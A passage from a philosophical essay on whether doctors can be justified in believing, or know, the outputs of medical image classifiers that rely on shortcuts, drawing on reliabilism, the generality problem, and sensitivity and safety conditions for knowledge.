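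reasoning score = size of pocket change ÷ (size of pocket change + size of outside change)

If altering the pocket typically moves the output by 0.3 and altering other parts moves it by 0.1, the reasoning score is 0.75. A score of 0.5 means that altering either moves the output equally. The researchers altered letters by masking them or replacing them with chemically similar ones.

| Classifier | AUC | Reasoning score | With masking | With replacement |
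|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.414 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.441 | 0.427 | 0.448 |
| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.521 | 0.440 | 0.586 |

The three classifiers predict about equally well, and the one with the highest AUC does not have the highest reasoning score. TAPB, from 2025, has a component that weights parts of the protein by their relevance to binding. The other two, from 2018 and 2019, lack such a component. TAPB had the highest reasoning score with both kinds of alteration, but its score was above 0.5 only with replacement.

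The differences between the classifiers are better established than the causes of those differences. The letters in a pocket mostly sit next to one another, but the researchers scattered the alterations outside the pocket along the whole string. Scattered alterations may disrupt a classifier more, which would lower the reasoning score even for a classifier that used the pocket properly. Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the database may omit some letters that affect binding. They could audit only 208 of the 379 proteins in the test data, and they never altered the drug, so they would not have detected a shortcut based on it.

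These experiments also have general weaknesses. An edited X-ray may look unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may respond to the editing itself, which is why DeGrave and colleagues needed their random patches. A change can also have no effect because the classifier can use another feature instead. If either the letter or the edge of the image is enough for an output of "Covid", altering only one will make no difference, and a researcher who tests each separately might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses neither. Researchers can also test only the features they think of changing.

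### Highlighting influential features

Saliency maps seem to avoid that last difficulty, because the user doesn't have to name a feature in advance. DeGrave and colleagues used a version that compares an X-ray with a set of reference images, gradually blends between the X-ray and each reference, and tracks how much each point contributes to the change in the output. The points that contribute most appear bright on the map.

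A bright region shows where the classifier found something, but not what it found. If it covers the lungs, the classifier may have used a cloudy patch or the contrast of the image, which is as visible in the lungs as anywhere else. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that respond only to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate the Covid images in a collection from the others, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both turned out to be shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. Developers can use this method to find shortcuts in the data before they train a classifier. It doesn't establish that a given classifier uses them, and it needs a separate detector for each property.

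Maps can also describe the classifier poorly. Tarantino and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 in which Julius Adebayo and others replaced a network's learned values with random ones, and some of the maps hardly changed. A map that highlights the lungs may therefore reflect the outlines in the X-ray more than anything the classifier learned about disease.

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether post hoc explanation methods help users detect shortcuts they don't already know about. They planted artificial shortcuts in training images and confirmed that the classifiers relied on them. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't already know what the shortcut was, especially when it was hard to see, as with a blurred background. Some methods also flagged shortcuts that the classifier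 wasn't using.

The Covid maps were more successful partly because letters and arrows are easy to see and obviously irrelevant, and partly because the researchers looked at many maps. Janizek told the Allen School that a system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only over a large number. A doctor who sees one map for one patient has much less evidence, and a sensible-looking map could make the doctor more confident than it should.

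Even an accurate map needs interpretation. Oh and Jin observe that the Covid maps showed reliance on letters in exactly the same way as reliance on cloudy lungs. The researchers could tell which was the shortcut because they knew what radiologists look for and where the images had come from.

### The Justification Deficit

Six years after the first Covid classifiers, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) write in *Beyond Perfect Scores* that it is often still unclear whether a biomedical system relies on true clinical signs or on spurious correlations. *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes measuring reliance on such correlations and treating it as a question about justification. It introduces the Justification Deficit, which measures how far a classifier's confident outputs depend on causally irrelevant features. A classifier that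 is often confident because of the shoulders would have a high deficit, and one that is confident only because of the lungs would have a low one.

In experiments on two benchmarks with known causal structure, high accuracy did not guarantee a low deficit. The paper also concludes that standard training routinely sacrifices "epistemic legitimacy" for better predictions, which fits the results from X-rays and proteins. A single number like the deficit would make it easier for developers to compare systems. But the experimenters knew which features in the benchmarks were irrelevant, and nobody has a complete list of such features for chest X-rays. A low deficit there would be reassuring only about whichever features were listed.

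The measure's name also suggests more than its score can establish. Justification belongs to a person's belief, in the sense that matters for knowledge. Suppose a classifier has a high deficit but an excellent record at the doctor's hospital, and the doctor has never heard of the deficit. The score changes neither the doctor's evidence nor the classifier's record, so internalists and reliabilists could both still call the doctor's belief justified. To conclude from the score that the belief is unjustified, we would have to assume that justification requires the classifier to use the right features, which is much of what is in dispute.

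The score matters more once the doctor learns of it, because it could then act as a defeater, information that removes a person's justification for a belief. A doctor who learns that the classifier depends heavily on the framing has a reason to doubt its outputs, at least until someone shows that the framing still correlates with the disease at this hospital.

A low deficit does not make a belief justified either. A classifier might use only the lungs and still be wrong half the time, because the signs it uses are faint or because other diseases also cause them. The deficit also describes a classifier's confident outputs in general, so it doesn't show what the classifier relied on in a particular case. A classifier with a high deficit could still have relied on the lungs for a given patient.

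### Two models with the same outputs

Suppose these practical difficulties disappeared, so that the classifier is never wrong and the explanation of how it works is perfectly accurate. Oh and Jin argue that these two facts alone would still not let us learn how the disease works by studying the classifier.

They distinguish a model's reliability, by which they mean how well its outputs match what happens, from the faithfulness of an explanation, or how accurately it describes the model. They then imagine two models that are right about every possible input. The first reaches its outputs through steps that match those of the phenomenon, and the second reaches the same outputs in some other way.

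Someone puts £1 in a jar in the first week, £2 in the second, £3 in the third, and so on. One program finds the total after n weeks by adding the deposits in order. Another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. Both give £55 after ten weeks, and they agree for any other number of weeks. A faithful explanation of the first program also describes how the money got into the jar, but an equally faithful explanation of the second does not, because the multiplication and halving don't correspond to anything that happened to the money.

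A scientist who has one of these models may not know which kind it is. If she knows that it is always right and that her explanation of it is faithful, she may conclude that the phenomenon works the way the model does. Her conclusion is true if she has the first model, but she would have exactly the same grounds for it with the second, and then it would be false. Oh and Jin say that if her belief is true only because she happened to get the right model, it is true by luck and so isn't knowledge. She is like the person looking at the stopped clock, except that nothing has broken and her model will never make a mistake.

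A developer could instead build the right structure into the model from the start, for instance by designing a Covid classifier that can only use the lungs. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may describe something real. But a scientist studying the model would not be discovering that Covid affects the lungs, because the developer already knew this and designed the model around it. The way the classifier analyses the lungs may also be quite unlike anything in the disease.

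The argument still allows scientists to learn from models if they also use outside knowledge. A faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which they can compare with established theory or test by experiment. This matters a great deal in drug research, where a model may point to a mechanism that nobody has studied. For the X-ray classifier, much of the outside knowledge already exists. Doctors know from medicine that Covid can cause cloudy patches, so they don't have to infer this from the classifier when a faithful explanation shows that its output depended on one.

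The scientist wants to know how a phenomenon works, while the doctor wants to know whether one patient has Covid. Oh and Jin accept that a model's track record may justify believing that a prediction is approximately right, even without an explanation of why.

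## Is a reliable classifier enough?

If a track record can justify believing a prediction that nobody can explain, perhaps it doesn't matter which features the classifier used. Reliabilists can argue for roughly this conclusion. On their view, a classifier that uses shoulder position could justify its users' beliefs just as well as one that uses the lungs, if its outputs are true as often.

### Goldman's theory

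Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, noted that perception, memory and careful reasoning can justify a belief, but wishful thinking and guesswork can't. Goldman proposed that the difference is reliability, the tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing it is one than someone who glimpses it in the distance, because people make fewer mistakes about things they see up close.

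The process does not have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also does not have to know that the process is reliable. People often forget where they learned something, but Goldman thought they could still be justified in believing it if they had learned it from good evidence and remembered it reliably.

Goldman added a condition to deal with people who ignore a defeater. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents tell him the memories are false. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, yet he goes on believing the memories. Goldman concluded that Jones isn't justified, because proper use of the evidence he already had would have led him to stop believing. The condition doesn't require people to gather all the evidence they could, so a doctor who has never asked for a saliency map can still be justified in believing a classifier's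 output.

Goldman counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of a belief-forming process. So two doctors who trust their classifiers because of equally good test results are using the same process, even if one classifier relies on the lungs and the other on the framing of the image. To tell the two cases apart, a reliabilist has to assess the classifiers as well as the doctors.

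### Reliabilism about algorithms

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, uses a theory called computational reliabilism to explain when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output. Under this theory, the belief is justified if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. Nobody has to trace how the algorithm reached the output. People can judge its reliability from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which include how people build, test, use and maintain it. He compares this with trusting a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users are skilled, and other scientists can check what they report.

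Durán divides the indicators into three groups. One is technical performance, including accuracy, error rates and results on data from new sources. A shortcut that works everywhere will only improve these results.

Some technical checks can't detect shortcuts at all. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort more than 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and reported an AUC of 0.954. To check that the network hadn't memorised its examples, they retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. But random labels destroy the correlation between the label and every feature, including any shortcut, so accuracy would have fallen whatever features the original network had used.

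Durán rejects Wu and Zhang's system because of a different group of indicators, which concern scientific practice and include the knowledge of the experts involved and how far the algorithm incorporates established concepts and theories. The system had no connection with research on crime, and Durán says that nobody could be justified in believing from facial traits alone that someone is a criminal. He contrasts it with BenevolentAI, a system that used known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs to identify an arthritis drug as a possible treatment for Covid. By this standard, a radiologist could object to a classifier that used the shoulders, however accurate it was, but only after finding out that it used them.

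The remaining indicators are social, such as debate, replication and scrutiny by the people who will use the outputs. Durán's example is a system, described by Rich Caruana and others in 2015, that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate because hospitals had given them extra care. Doctors who thought the rating assumed ordinary care might have sent these patients home, and the correlation would then have stopped holding. Doctors could recognise the mistake because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they might not notice a shortcut based on scanner type.

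It is unclear what the indicators add to accuracy. If they are only evidence that most outputs are true, they give no reason to object to a shortcut that never causes errors. Durán doubts that the face classifier would stay accurate on larger and more varied data, but he also says its outputs would be unjustified however accurate it was. This suggests that a connection with scientific knowledge is a separate requirement. A computational reliabilist who accepts such a requirement can object to a shortcut that keeps working, but the objection is not based on the proportion of true outputs.

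Grote, Genin and Sullivan also argue, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, that some of the indicators rely on experts who already have good standards for using a model, but machine learning often disrupts those standards. Judges, for instance, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of risk. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the guidance it was supposed to provide. The problem is less serious for chest X-rays than for fields where nobody yet knows which features matter.

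### The case for accepting a lasting shortcut

A reliabilist who cares only about the proportion of true beliefs can argue as follows:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no evidence against it.
2. A shortcut makes a process less reliable only if it leads to more false outputs.
3. If a classifier was reliable in testing and its shortcut stays correlated with the target in deployment, the shortcut does not lead to more false outputs there.
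4. So, if nothing else has made the classifier less reliable, a user with no contrary evidence is justified in believing its outputs.

This argument doesn't justify the shortcuts that have caused the most trouble. The Covid classifiers lost half their predictive performance at outside hospitals, and a reliabilist can reject them for that reason alone. Vandenburgh describes the position he opposes as the view that relying on a strange feature is a problem only if it makes a classifier less reliable in practice.

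The third premise depends on what it means for a process to tend to produce true beliefs. Goldman considered defining this tendency as how often the beliefs are actually true in the long run, or as how often they would be true in a range of realistic situations, including some that never happen. He left the choice open because we usually assume the two figures are about the same.

When a classifier relies on a shortcut, how often it is actually right can differ greatly from how often it would be right across the situations that could realistically arise. Suppose the staff of the invented clinic never change how they assign rooms, though they easily could. The classifier is reliable if we count what actually happens, but much less clearly so if we count what could realistically happen. In an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán measured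 reliability by actual frequency, but by 2025 he preferred the second measure, which he calls propensity.

Propensity still doesn't rule out every shortcut. If very ill patients are usually too weak to stand, hospitals will tend to X-ray them lying down, and a classifier could use their position to predict disease. That correlation could hold across different rooms, scanners and cities.

### Accuracy without information

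Reliability can also be misleading when no shortcut is involved. In a group of 10,000 patients, 200 (2%) have a disease. One classifier never reports the disease, a second reports it in 2% of patients chosen at random, and a third examines each image. The third detects 90% of the ill patients but also reports the disease in 5% of the healthy ones.

| | Never reports disease | Reports it at random | Examines the image |
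|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs correct | 9,800 of 10,000 (98%) | 9,608 of 10,000 (96.1%) | 9,490 of 10,000 (94.9%) |
| "Ill" outputs correct | No such outputs | 4 of 200 (2%) | 180 of 670 (27%) |
| "Healthy" outputs correct | 9,800 of 10,000 (98%) | 9,604 of 9,800 (98%) | 9,310 of 9,330 (99.8%) |

The only classifier that uses the images is the least accurate of the three. The one that always outputs "healthy" is the most accurate, but its outputs carry no information about any patient, because each patient has a 98% chance of being healthy both before and after the output.

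Measuring "ill" and "healthy" outputs separately is an improvement. It shows that the random classifier's "ill" outputs are almost worthless, and that a doctor shouldn't accept the image classifier's "ill" outputs outright, since 73% of them are wrong. But it still makes the random classifier's "healthy" outputs look good, because 98% of them are correct.

Two other measures are proportions of patients instead of outputs. Recall is the proportion of ill patients whom the classifier reports as ill, and specificity is the proportion of healthy patients whom it reports as healthy. The classifier that never reports the disease has perfect specificity and zero recall. Palermos (2023) argues that reliabilists have neglected both measures, which matter when the aim is to know most or all cases of something, such as most of the people who have caught a virus.

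A reliabilist could accept that the doctor is justified in believing a patient is healthy, and say this is because the disease is rare. A doctor who knew how rare it was would have been equally justified without the classifier. Alternatively, the reliabilist could require an output to change the probability of the target. That would exclude classifiers with constant or random outputs, but not those that use shortcuts. In the clinic, an output of "ill" made illness much more probable, even though the classifier used only the marker.

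### Which process, and which cases?

Only repeatable processes can be reliable or unreliable. A doctor comes to believe a particular output only once, so to measure the reliability of that act, we have to treat it as an example of some general type of process. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) argues that reliabilists have no good way to choose the type.

In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and correctly believes that there is a maple tree nearby. What she did can accurately be described as forming a belief by sight, identifying a tree from the shape of its leaves, or identifying a tree behind a solid object, the window. People are fairly reliable at the first, better at the second, and very bad at the third, since most solid objects aren't transparent.

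Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution: it must provide a general rule for choosing the type, the rule must give plausible verdicts, and it must not rely on a separate judgement about whether the person's evidence is good. They examine proposals based on common sense, science and context, and conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

The same difficulty affects classifiers, because accuracy depends on which cases we count. Grote and colleagues define the accuracy of a classifier *f* as the probability that *f*(X) = Y for an input X and its correct label Y, drawn from some distribution of cases. Suppose we add a second hospital to the clinic example, also with 1,000 patients, where the marker is unrelated to illness.

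| Cases counted | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| All patients at both hospitals | 1,612 of 2,000 (80.6%) |
| Patients at the clinic | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| Clinic images where marker and illness disagree | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Clinic images where marker and illness agree | 950 of 950 (100%) |

The last two figures can't determine whether the doctor is justified. The classifier uses only the marker, so grouping images by whether the marker matches the illness is the same as grouping them by whether the output is correct.

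Choosing between the other two figures is harder. The 95% figure seems more relevant than 80.6% because the doctor works at the clinic, but the patient may also have come in at night or be over 80, and the classifier's accuracy may differ for each of those groups. Durán accepts that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and not another, and thinks this helps explain the difficulties of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for diagnosing and treating cancer. Watson succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best diagnoses.

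The philosopher Stefan Buijsman has proposed defining the process broadly but measuring its reliability over a restricted range of cases. A doctor who simply believes the outputs reasons the same way each time, so it is hard to divide the process into narrower types by looking at the doctor's reasoning. The range needs restricting because almost any classifier would be unreliable if we counted every possible input. In a 2019 experiment, an image classifier recognised vehicles in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97% of possible poses, and labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Errors on unusual poses are a poor reason to distrust the classifier when it identifies an upright bus.

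As Grote and colleagues explain, Buijsman sets the range by similarity to the actual input, and it must be large enough to show that the connection between input and output isn't an accident. He also restricts it to beliefs with similar content. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that software for classifying gender from photographs was about 99% accurate for white men but as low as 65.3% for another group. On Buijsman's view, a user could be justified in believing the software's output about a white man but not about someone from the group for which it was least accurate.

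The range of cases must not be so small that a lucky method looks reliable. Someone who tries to multiply by adding will get the right answer for 2 × 2, but addition isn't a reliable way to multiply. For the same reason, we can't choose the range by finding the cases the classifier gets right.

It is unclear how Buijsman's proposal applies to a lasting shortcut. If the clinic's marker is removed from an ill patient's X-ray, only a small part of the image changes and the patient is still ill, but the classifier will say the patient is healthy. The classifier is therefore unreliable if the range includes many such images, but it does well if the range includes mainly images that the clinic is likely to produce. Buijsman limits the range to plausible changes, but a missing marker is plausible, so the answer still depends on how many such images we include. His requirement that reliability not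 be accidental may not help either, because he suggests that training can make a classifier's reliability non-accidental, and training made this classifier use the marker.

### The clairvoyant and Mr Truetemp

Other critics object that reliability isn't enough if the believer is unaware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes an example that Laurence BonJour published in 1980. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence that he has it or that such a power is possible. One day it makes him believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, but BonJour thinks Norman isn't justified in holding it.

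Keith Lehrer gave a similar example in 1990. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp believes it is 104 degrees, without checking or wondering why the thought occurred to him. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature, because he has no idea that these thoughts are reliable.

One reliabilist reply, which Goldman developed in 1992, is that we judge a belief by comparing how it was formed with methods we have learned to trust or distrust. Clairvoyance resembles the supposed psychic powers we have learned to distrust, so we judge Norman unjustified even when someone tells us his power works. This may explain our reaction, but it leaves open whether the reaction is correct.

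Jack Lyons instead adds a condition to reliabilism. He holds that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a cognitive system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Norman's power seems not to have developed this way, and a surgeon implanted Truetemp's device, so neither meets the condition. The reply is less useful for classifiers, because a doctor who believes an output based on test results is making an inference.

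A doctor who saw the word "Covid" on a screen and believed it without knowing anything about the software would be in Norman's position. By Durán's 2025 definition, the doctor would be justified if a reliable algorithm had produced the word. In the earlier manuscript, Durán wrote that we have justification once we have identified the right indicators, which this doctor hasn't done. Requiring users to identify the indicators would deal with the objection, but it would make justification depend partly on what the user has found out.

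Norman and Truetemp could solve their problem by keeping records. If Norman checked his hunches against the newspapers for a year and found them always right, he would have good reason to trust the next one. The doctor with the Covid classifier has read its test results and so already has this kind of reason.

### Justification and knowledge

Even if the doctor is justified, reliabilism about justification doesn't settle whether the doctor knows that the patient has Covid. Goldman accepted that a justified true belief may not meet the other requirements for knowledge that philosophers have discussed since Gettier. For example, someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a justified belief, because reading a clock is a reliable way to tell the time, but doesn't know what time it is. Vandenburgh can therefore accept that users of an accurate classifier are justified and still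 deny that they know its outputs are correct.

Some reliabilists have proposed stronger conditions for knowledge. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, Goldman's 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition* combined global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, with local reliability, which covers situations linked to the one in question. The clinic's classifier could be right about nearly every patient it assesses, and so be globally reliable. But if an ill patient had looked a little better, the staff would have used the ordinary room, and the classifier would have output "healthy".

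## Could the output easily have been wrong?

Goldman's local reliability depends on what would have happened in slightly different circumstances, and two other conditions on knowledge, sensitivity and safety, develop the same idea. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false, and safe if it could not easily have been false. Although the conditions are similar, a belief can meet one and fail the other, and neither rules out every output that comes from a shortcut.

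### Sensitivity

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that someone knows a proposition P by a method M only if they would not have believed P by M had P been false. Philosophers usually explain this with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. One world is closer than another if it is more like the actual world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that a belief is sensitive if the person does not hold it in the closest world where it is false. Someone who sees a tree in the garden has a sensitive belief that it is there, because they wouldn't believe it if nobody had planted the tree.

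The method matters because a person might have reached the same belief in another way. Mortini (2022), in *Knowledge and Legal Proof Between Modality and Explanation*, quotes Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her he was well to spare her feelings. She would then hold a false belief, but she would have formed it from what the family said and not from seeing him, so she does know he is well when he visits. The doctor's method is to believe what the classifier outputs for an X-ray, so we must ask what the classifier would have output if the patient had been healthy.

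Suppose an infected patient's shoulders sit high in the frame and the classifier outputs "Covid" for that reason alone. If the technician positions everyone that way, a healthy patient would have had the same output, so the doctor's belief is insensitive. Suppose instead that only patients too ill to stand lie down for their X-rays, and that lying down raises the shoulders. Had this patient been healthy, he would have stood, his shoulders would have been lower, and the output would have been different. The doctor's belief is then sensitive, even though the classifier ignored the lungs.

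The same is true of most patients in the invented clinic, where the staff send people who look unwell to the room with the marker. If these patients hadn't been ill, most of them wouldn't have looked unwell or been sent to that room. Sensitivity is therefore compatible with relying on a shortcut that would have been absent without the disease.

The sensitivity requirement also seems to exclude some ordinary knowledge. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and believes a few minutes later that it is in the basement. He seems to know this, but his belief is insensitive because he would still have believed it if the bag had snagged on the way down. The same is true of a doctor who relies on a sample having reached the laboratory. Cases like this persuaded many philosophers to replace sensitivity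 with safety.

### Safety

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Ernie's belief is safe if the chute is clear, because a lot would have to change for the bag to get stuck. If a bolt sticks out halfway down and the bag only just missed it, his belief could easily have been false, but then we no longer want to say that he knows.

An error can be close without being probable. Suppose someone holds a ticket in a large lottery and, after the draw but before hearing the result, believes the ticket has lost. The chance of error is tiny, but the ticket would have won if just a few balls had fallen differently, so Pritchard counts the error as close and the belief as unsafe.

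The best-known defenders of safety define it differently. Ernest Sosa requires that the person would not believe P without P being true. Timothy Williamson allows no errors in similar cases, and sometimes counts errors about other propositions that the person reaches by a similar method. Duncan Pritchard allows no errors in the closest worlds but tolerates a few in worlds slightly further away.

These details matter in the doctor's case. A classifier that makes the occasional mistake on unusual patients might satisfy Pritchard's version but not Williamson's. It also matters whether we count mistakes about other patients. On Sosa's version we don't, because the doctor's belief is about this patient and the next patient's output concerns a different proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason for counting mistakes about other propositions. Someone might toss a coin to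 choose between two equations and so come to believe that 42 × 17 = 714. That belief could not have been false, because arithmetic is the same in every possible world, but the coin could easily have led them to believe the other equation, which is wrong.

A belief can also be sensitive without being safe, the reverse of Ernie's case. In Goldman's example, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to be right. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about her temperature, so her actual belief is sensitive. But in other close worlds she reads the thermometer and believes a wrong reading, so her belief is not safe.

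Williamson warns that we can't apply safety mechanically, because deciding whether a case is similar enough to count depends partly on whether we think the person knows. That limits how much an argument from safety, including one about classifiers, can prove to someone who disagrees about the case.

### The gull and the warbler

Vandenburgh argues that relying on a shortcut makes an output unsafe. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies a gull in front of water, but would call any bird in front of water a gull. We can treat the picture as a combination of an animal and an independently chosen background. If we keep the water and replace the gull with a warbler, the classifier will still output "gull", wrongly. Vandenburgh takes this second picture to be a similar possibility, so the belief that the first bird is a gull is unsafe and isn't knowledge.

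The argument applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes in practice, but it depends on the warbler picture being a close possibility. It is one on a pond where both birds feed, since the photographer could have pointed the camera a little to the left. Far out at sea, much more would have to change. If the gull had flown off, the photographer would probably have photographed another gull or only water.

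Vandenburgh points out that we can change the animal and the background separately, and suggests that other factors may explain much of their correlation. Neither point shows that a picture of a warbler on the open sea could easily have occurred. Anyone with editing software can make one, and a technician can raise a healthy patient's shoulders, but people can do many things that could not easily have happened.

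A shortcut makes a correct output unsafe if the target could easily have been absent while the shortcut remained. The argument works better with this condition, and the clinic meets it. Forty healthy patients looked unwell enough to get the marker, and many of the ill patients could easily have been just tired or hungover.

In the version of the clinic where only one healthy patient in 800 gets the marker, the low rate doesn't show whether the output could easily have been wrong. If a bad night's sleep is enough to get a healthy person sent to the separate room, an error could easily have happened, even if it seldom does. If the staff send only patients with symptoms that healthy people almost never have, an error could not easily have happened.

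### Similar images and similar situations

A classifier represents each X-ray as a grid of numbers, so we might try to calculate which possibilities are close. We could measure the distance between two images by averaging how much their brightness differs at each point. A possible situation would then be close if its image were within some fixed distance of the actual one.

Vandenburgh gives two reasons why this won't work. If the patient stood a few centimetres to one side, the situation would be almost the same, but the edges of the ribs would fall on different points of the grid, and the average difference could be large. An extreme example is a picture of black and white stripes, each one point wide. Moving the stripes sideways by one point turns every black point white and every white point black, so the new picture is as different from the original as it could be.

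The measure can also be far too small. Suppose a patient has Covid and the X-ray shows it. In another possible situation, the patient is healthy, but someone has broken into the hospital's records and replaced the X-ray with one identical to the one in the first situation. The difference between the images is zero, even though a great deal would have to change to get from the first situation to the second.

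A test on slightly altered images therefore doesn't establish whether an output is safe. It may include changes that would almost never happen and leave out ones that happen daily. Developers might find a better measure of which situations are close, but Vandenburgh points out that we would have to check it against our own judgements of closeness, so it couldn't replace them.

### How the setting matters

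In a case that Goldman published in 1976, a man drives through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes it is a barn. His eyesight is good, his belief is true, and a real barn caused it. But he could easily have been looking at a fake, and most philosophers conclude that he doesn't know it is a barn. He would know if he saw the same barn in an ordinary area.

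This verdict is less secure than the one about the stopped clock. Vandenburgh's *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge* cites experiments from 2014 in which many people said that the driver does know. It would also be less clear that the driver could easily have made a mistake if the nearest fake barn were too far away for him to have reached it.

Vandenburgh describes a similar problem for a classifier that reliably distinguishes Covid patients from healthy ones but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, a doctor could know from the classifier's output that a patient has Covid. In a hospital with many SARS patients, the same output would be unsafe even for a patient who did have Covid, because that patient could easily have been someone with SARS. This can happen even if the classifier doesn't use a shortcut. It might use only the cloudy patches in the lungs,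 which both diseases can cause, so using the right features isn't enough to make an output safe.

To explain why the number of SARS patients matters, Vandenburgh suggests treating the patient as a random draw from the hospital's patients. A possibility is then close if its probability, given the classifier's output, is above some threshold. Suppose the classifier outputs "Covid" for 200 patients at each of two hospitals, and one of these patients has SARS at the first hospital while 60 do at the second. The probability that a "Covid" patient has SARS is 0.5% at the first and 30% at the second. With a threshold of 5%, SARS is a close possibility only at the second.

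This proposal fits badly with the argument about gulls. If warblers almost never appear in front of water, the probability that a "gull" output is wrong is below any sensible threshold, so the output is safe even though the classifier used the water. A threshold also gives the wrong result for the lottery ticket, because the probability of winning is far below 5% and winning would no longer count as a close possibility. Vandenburgh could keep the argument about gulls by dropping the threshold, but he would then need another explanation of why SARS matters in one hospital and not the other.

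### Attacks that might happen

Researchers have found many ways to make a classifier give a chosen output by tampering with its input. In 2019, Jiawei Su and others did this by changing a single pixel. If a classifier is this easy to fool, it may seem that nobody can know anything from its outputs.

Vandenburgh replies that people are easy to fool too. A good liar can deceive us, and a zoo could paint its mules to look like zebras. These possibilities don't stop us from learning things from honest people or from recognising zebras at ordinary zoos, because they are remote in normal circumstances. Likewise, the mere possibility of an attack on a classifier doesn't remove its users' knowledge, which depends on how likely an attack is where they use the classifier.

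Where attacks are common, a doctor could lack knowledge even when nobody has touched the X-ray, just as the driver lacks knowledge when he looks at a real barn. A hospital could deal with this by making the classifier harder to fool or by keeping attackers away from the images. Keeping attackers away isn't possible with social media posts, which anyone can alter before uploading.

The same reasoning weakens the claim that every shortcut makes outputs unsafe. A warbler pasted onto a picture of the open sea is as contrived as a painted mule. If painted mules don't matter at an ordinary zoo, it is hard to see why the pasted warbler should matter to someone with an ordinary photograph of a gull.

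### When an irrelevant feature makes no difference

Even where the target could easily change without the shortcut, an irrelevant feature won't necessarily make an output unsafe. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, which is also 0 or 1. The model calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports that x = 1 if z exceeds 0.5. Otherwise it reports that x = 0.

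| x | y | z | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | x = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | x = 1 |

The value of y affects the calculation in the last row, and software that highlights influential features could reasonably highlight y. But y never affects the report, which is always correct. If we change the formula to z = x + 0.6y, the model will be wrong when x is 0 and y is 1, because z will be 0.6.

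The Covid classifiers could have resembled either formula. Suppose high shoulders multiply the predicted odds of Covid by 700 for every patient, as they roughly did for the one patient DeGrave and colleagues tested. Suppose also that the classifier outputs "Covid" when the odds are better than even. If healthy lungs on their own give odds of 1 to 10,000, high shoulders raise them only to about 1 to 14, and the classifier still outputs "healthy". If healthy lungs give odds of 1 to 100, high shoulders raise them to 7 to 1, and the classifier outputs "Covid" for a healthy patient.

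So a saliency map that highlights the shoulders is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the output is unsafe. To show that, researchers would have to find that the shoulders can change the output for a healthy patient, and that such a patient could easily have turned up.

### Problems for safety itself

Safety may also be the wrong condition. In a case from Pritchard that Mortini discusses, Temp reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer. A guardian angel secretly adjusts the heating so the temperature always matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are true in every close world, so they are safe. But he doesn't know the temperature, because the thermometer isn't responding to it.

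Suppose, similarly, that a classifier always outputs "ill", and a hospital uses it on a ward that admits only patients whose illness a laboratory has confirmed. A visiting doctor who doesn't know about this rule believes the classifier's outputs. The doctor's beliefs will be true, and while the rule is in force they could not easily have been false, but the doctor has learned nothing about any patient from the classifier. Safety could still be necessary for knowledge without being sufficient, so the case doesn't refute it as a requirement, but it does show that some safe beliefs are true for the wrong reason.

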